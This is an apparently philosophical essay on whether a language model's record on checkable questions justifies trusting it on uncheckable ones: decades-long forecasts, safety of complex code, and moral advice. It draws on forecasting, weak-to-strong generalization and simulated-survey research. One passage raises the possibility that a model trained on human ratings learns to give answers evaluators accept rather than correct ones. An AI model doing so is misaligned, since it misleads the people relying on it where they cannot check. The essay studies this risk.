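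In *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay defends Elgin's view against seven objections, including that people could get the same benefits by exploring a position without accepting it. He replies with experiments in which groups with genuine dissenters did better than groups in which someone only played devil's advocate. This supports Elgin, but if the lawyer argues for an answer she no longer believes, she may be more like the devil's advocate than the dissenter.

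Christensen also objects that even if research goes best when investigators are irrationally confident in their pet theories, that wouldn't make their confidence rational. Kraay answers that Elgin's argument is meant to show that holding firm can be rational, so critics can't assume it isn't. He adds that the benefits to the community include knowledge and true beliefs, not only practical gains. Even so, a client who wants to know whether he can buy parts elsewhere needs the lawyer's honest estimate of the probability, whatever position she accepts for the sake of legal debate.

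Kraay thinks the most serious objection is that nobody can be confident enough that holding firm will help. To know this, the lawyer would have to predict how her persistence would affect her opponents, other lawyers and eventually the courts. He replies that knowing this would entitle her to hold firm, but that it is too much to require of anyone. His reply leaves unclear what entitles her to hold firm without that knowledge. His suggestion to judge a general rule for the whole community is more promising, because researchers can compare groups that follow different rules even if no member can predict the effects of a single decision.

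Elgin is writing about peers, and the model has a better record than the lawyer. But the firm could still benefit if the lawyer reported her disagreements instead of quietly adopting the model's answers. If their errors are independent, she and the model disagree on 26 of every 100 questions, and she is right on 8 of those. If she always defers, the firm gets 90 answers right. If she sends the 26 disputes to a specialist who always settles them correctly, it gets 98 right. If her errors and the model's overlap on 5 questions instead of 2, the specialist sees 20 disputes and the firm gets 95 right. For this to work, she has to write down her own answer before she sees the model's.

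## Can success on checkable questions support deference on uncheckable ones?

When the lawyer and the model disagree about a clause, a court may one day settle which of them was right. Her client also asks the model questions that nobody can settle for him in time. Will courts still enforce clauses like his in twenty years? Is the million-line program that the model wrote to run his machines free of dangerous faults? If the clause is unenforceable, would it still be wrong to break a promise he freely made? The model has done well wherever people could check it, so he expects it to do well here too. He reasons like this:

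1. The model is right on most questions that people can check.
2. The same competence produces its answers to questions that people can't check.
3. So it is probably right on most of those too.

The firm's test supports step 1. People tend to leave step 2 unstated, and the firm's test doesn't support it.

### Why a longer record doesn't help

Suppose the client considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the model is right on 90% of all yes-or-no questions, or it is right on 90% of the checkable ones and 50% of the rest. He would expect the same score under both possibilities on any test he could run. Adding 5,000 checked cases to the record would therefore leave them equally likely, and his estimate of the chance that the model is right on an uncheckable question would stay at 70%.

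The lawyer could find out whether a feature of a question mattered by comparing the model's success rates on questions with and without that feature. That doesn't work when the feature is that nobody can check the answer, because nobody can measure the model's success rate on those questions.

There is also a reason to expect models to perform differently on questions that can't be checked. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human evaluators rate highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that this works very well when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. A model trained this way might have learned to find right answers, or to find answers that evaluators accept. These two abilities produce the same record on questions that evaluators always judge correctly, but they can lead to different answers on other questions.

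The client therefore needs other evidence for step 2. He could sort checkable questions by how closely they resemble the uncheckable ones and see whether the model's accuracy falls as the resemblance increases. He could save the model's answers to open questions and score them if someone later settles those questions. Knowing how the model reaches its answers would also help. How much of this evidence he can get depends on which of his three questions he is asking.

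### Forecasts for months and for decades

Forecasting is the most favourable case, because the answers eventually arrive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, GPT-4 alone did worse than human experts. A year later, twelve models together were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. A benchmark from the same period used Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts. Superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the leading models between 0.122 and 0.136. Models have improved a great deal since then. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of human entrants.

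That tournament covered events over a single summer. *Hindcast* (2026), which tests models on past prediction markets, dates each forecast to the day before the market closes. Both are sensible ways to collect many scores quickly, but neither tests forecasts as long-range as the client's question about the 2040s.

A forecaster can also get a good Brier score just by knowing how often events of a certain kind happen. If 10% of the events in a test happen, someone who answers "10%" to every question scores 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares models with such a constant forecast. For a legal change twenty years away, the client may not know of any such frequency to start from.

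*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models and markets both generally became more accurate as the time left before an event was decided got shorter. Some models beat the market further out, but the market did best near the end because it reacted faster to news. The shortest interval in this comparison was three hours, so it would be reckless to extend the trend to twenty years.

A simple calculation shows how little short forecasts reveal about long ones. Suppose a model would be right on 90% of yes-or-no questions that were decided at once. Each year, there is a probability d that something unforeseen makes its forecast no better than a coin toss. After t years, its accuracy is

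0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − d)^t

| Yearly chance of such a surprise (d) | After one month | After one year | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 72% |
| 10% | 89.7% | 86.0% | 55% |

A 20-year forecast is quite useful in one of these worlds and nearly worthless in the other. But it would take almost 60,000 one-month questions for the difference in accuracy to reach two standard errors.

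There is a little direct evidence about people. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts covering up to 25 years that people had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts reached further ahead, on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. This link between short-range skill and lasting accuracy gives step 2 some support. However, the study covered only a few slow-moving topics, and nobody has a 25-year record for a language model.

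Researchers could test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by training a model only on text from before 2000 and asking it about 2020. They would have to keep later text out of the training data, and the results would apply to a current model only if the two models forecast in similar ways.

### From easy problems to hard ones

The client will never learn that his program is safe. Even if it runs for a year without trouble, it may still have a fault that only an unusual combination of inputs would trigger. He has to decide whether the model's success on programs that engineers can check carries over to one that is too complicated for them to check.

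Burns and colleagues studied a related problem at OpenAI in 2023: what happens when a supervisor trains a model that is more capable than the supervisor? They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and did the following:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, including some that it got wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
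3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the larger model had achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here, the student is the larger model trained on the faulty labels, and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to make confident predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor. The results were much worse for reward modelling, where a model predicts which replies people will prefer.

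So a model can be right where the source of its training labels was wrong, and the client shouldn't assume that the model knows only what its evaluators knew. But Burns and colleagues could measure this only because they had the correct answers, and they note that nobody will have these for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. They also note that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. Finally, they warn that their models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made the hidden ability easier to bring out than it would be in a superhuman model.

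Later theoretical work says more about when a student should improve on its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a weak teacher's own accuracy and calibration limit the student, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's flawed labels too closely. For one type of task, it proves that under certain assumptions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

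This result is attractive because one can measure the disagreement without an answer key. But the client would still need some reason to think the assumptions hold for his program.

Other researchers have trained models on easy problems and tested them on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that this often worked about as well as training on hard problems, on questions ranging from primary-school science to college level. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported less encouraging results for models that generate solutions, which did worse when moved from easy problems to hard ones and also from hard to easy.

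Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, think that earlier studies may have been too optimistic because they relied on human ideas of difficulty and only two or three levels. They instead sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels by how well thousands of models had answered them, then trained seven fairly small models on one level at a time. The models improved less the further a level was from the one they had trained on, and sometimes did worse than with no extra training.

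These experiments concern what a model learns from easy problems, while the client wants to know what he can infer from its success on them. The more important result for him may be that problems' difficulty for humans hardly matched their difficulty for models. In one set of maths problems, those with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another the correlation was −0.08. A task that an engineer considers only slightly harder than those the model has already done could therefore be far harder for the model.

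The formula that Kordi and colleagues used to estimate difficulty also reveals a gap in step 2. If a model's ability is θ and a question's difficulty is β,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Take a model that gets 95% of problems right at one level of difficulty:

| Increase in β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 95% | 87% | 72% | 49% |

The model has the same competence in every column, so step 2 is true, but the model still fails on about half of the hardest problems. The client therefore also needs to know how hard his problem is for the model. Researchers estimate β from scored answers, so they can't estimate it that way for a problem that nobody can score.

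In technical work, though, people can often check parts of an answer. A mathematician may be able to verify a proof that she could never have found. Engineers can test sections of the client's program separately, or ask the model to write a simpler one that they can understand. If a proof-checking program confirms that the code can never open a certain valve while the pump is running, the client can believe this without relying on the model's record.

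### Is there an independent check on moral advice?

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that moral expertise lacks the independent check that weather forecasting has. A layperson can score a forecaster by looking out of the window, just as Goldman's novice could score an astronomer by watching for the eclipse. But to score a moral adviser on hard cases, the layperson must use her own moral judgment, so she faces Grundmann's circle again. The Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains that, on McGrath's view, if we can't independently identify who is better at moral questions, we should treat other people as our peers on them and give their opinions equal weight.

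In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath raises a further problem for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such facts exist and some are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to those people should then be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Yet it seems odd to accept purely on an expert's word that eating meat is permissible. McGrath presents this as a puzzle and doesn't claim to solve it definitively.

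*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that deference seems odd here because it is deference to a peer. McGrath's puzzle concerns cases where the adviser knows no more of the relevant facts than you do and is no less biased or tired. The paper argues that deferring to someone who is your equal in these respects would be suspicious on other subjects too. Asking a friend in the non-profit sector which charity saves the most lives per dollar is quite different, as is asking a colleague to grade a student who annoys you.

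This distinction helps the client. The model may be better than he is at predicting whether breaking the promise would put the supplier's staff out of work, and one could score such predictions. It also has no grudge against the supplier. But a record of successful predictions doesn't show that the model can judge how much a promise should count against the client's profits.

Ben Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* challenges the claim that we must treat our moral opponents as peers. He argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality are now in a position to reject that claim on those issues. If he is right, an answer key for scoring AI models could include answers to some controversial moral questions, but an opponent of marriage equality would not accept the resulting scores.

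Another reply is that advice can be checked by its effects on people's lives. If the lives of those who follow someone's advice keep getting better, while nothing else important has changed, perhaps the best explanation is that the adviser knows what is right. Recognizing some improvements, such as a family no longer fighting, takes only elementary moral judgment. But the right choice may leave someone worse off. If the client loses £100,000 by keeping his promise, this doesn't show that keeping it was a mistake. An adviser who always told people to do what they wanted might also leave many of them happy while harming others who never asked for advice.

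Some philosophers think the demand for an independent check is too strong, because nobody has one for their own moral judgment either. This seems right, but it only puts the client and the model in the same position, which gives the client no reason to prefer the model's answer. There is also no neutral description of a moral expert. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being one depend on one's moral theory. For example, an adviser's skill at predicting consequences would be much more important to someone who thinks only consequences matter than to someone who thinks promises bind regardless of them.

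### Ratings of a model's moral advice

AI models have done well in studies comparing their moral advice with that of humans. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, without telling them who had written each one. They rated GPT-4's explanations above human ones on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

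The participants had no answer key, so these ratings record only whether the advice seemed correct to them. If they rated advice by whether they agreed with it, they would favour an adviser who shared their mistakes, just as the lawyer would if she scored models against her own opinions. Clear and sympathetic writing could also raise ratings, whatever the advice said.

The ratings are still good evidence of how people receive the advice. If the client wants help understanding both sides of his problem, he has some reason to expect to find the model's explanation thoughtful.

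### Simulated philosophers

The client might ask the model to answer as twenty different ethicists would, instead of asking for its own moral opinion. If it answers all twenty times that he should keep his promise, that looks like expert agreement.

Shi and Haupt (2026) give a reason for caution in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They gave seven language models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialities and where they had studied, and asked for each philosopher's views on 100 questions. With answers coded from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance per question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models, or 1.4 to 2.4 times lower. On the project's web page, where Shi and Haupt code the answers differently, the models' variance is 1.8 to 3.6 times lower.

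The models also relied too much on philosophers' specialities when predicting their views. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the average difference was 69 points. The models were worst at predicting views on religion and did poorly on applied ethics, the field the client is asking about.

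The philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, perhaps mostly in areas they knew well. The models may also contain more information about the disagreement than their answers show. Suppose 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 40% reject it. A model that gives the most likely answer for each of them will answer "accept" every time, even if it estimates the split correctly. Shi and Haupt used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, so this probably explains part of the result.

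Two other studies support this explanation. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept 67–85% of the variance in real survey answers, while an ordinary statistical method kept 72%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that a model gave the same answer in over 94% of calls on tasks where its answers should have varied, although it could describe the correct spread when asked.

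The problem extends beyond philosophers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that the opinions of simulated people in Singapore varied only about a quarter as much as those of real people, measured by standard deviation. On each of seven questions about ethical norms, every simulated person gave the same answer.

Simulations can still get averages roughly right. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated physicists and philosophers of science rated 30 statements, and their average agreement was typically within about 9 percentage points of the real groups' average. But if the client relied on the twenty simulated ethicists, he could easily mistake a disputed question for a settled one. He would do better to ask the model what share of ethicists hold each view and why, then check its answer against published surveys. Neither kind of study tests whether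 a model's own moral views are correct.

### How the three cases compare

The link between checkable and uncheckable questions is strongest in forecasting. One-year and twenty-year forecasts are about the same world, and forecasts over intermediate periods can be used to measure how fast accuracy falls. With the program, the client can also move gradually from simple tasks to complicated ones, but he doesn't know where his own task falls on that scale. Later discoveries and partial checks can correct him on some technical questions. In both cases, a good record should raise his confidence somewhat, but less than it would for a question like those in the test.

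For the moral question, he might try to build a record from cases everyone agrees on, such as whether it is wrong to torture babies for fun. Any model trained on enough human writing should get these right. He therefore can't use a perfect score to tell a model with moral insight from one that repeats common opinion, and the two may give different answers to the questions he wants help with.

A harder test would use questions that most people once got wrong. Suppose researchers trained a model only on text from before 1750, most of it by writers who accepted slavery, and the model concluded that slavery was wrong. That would be some evidence of moral insight, at least for anyone who agrees with that conclusion. But the researchers would still be grading the model against present-day moral beliefs, and its success would be little evidence that it is right about questions on which people remain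 divided.

If nobody has ever checked an answer to a kind of question, even by an imperfect method the client accepts, he has no scores from which to estimate the model's accuracy on such questions. Its 90% accuracy on contract clauses then gives him no reason to change his mind about the promise. The model may still give him an argument he hadn't considered, which he can judge for himself.
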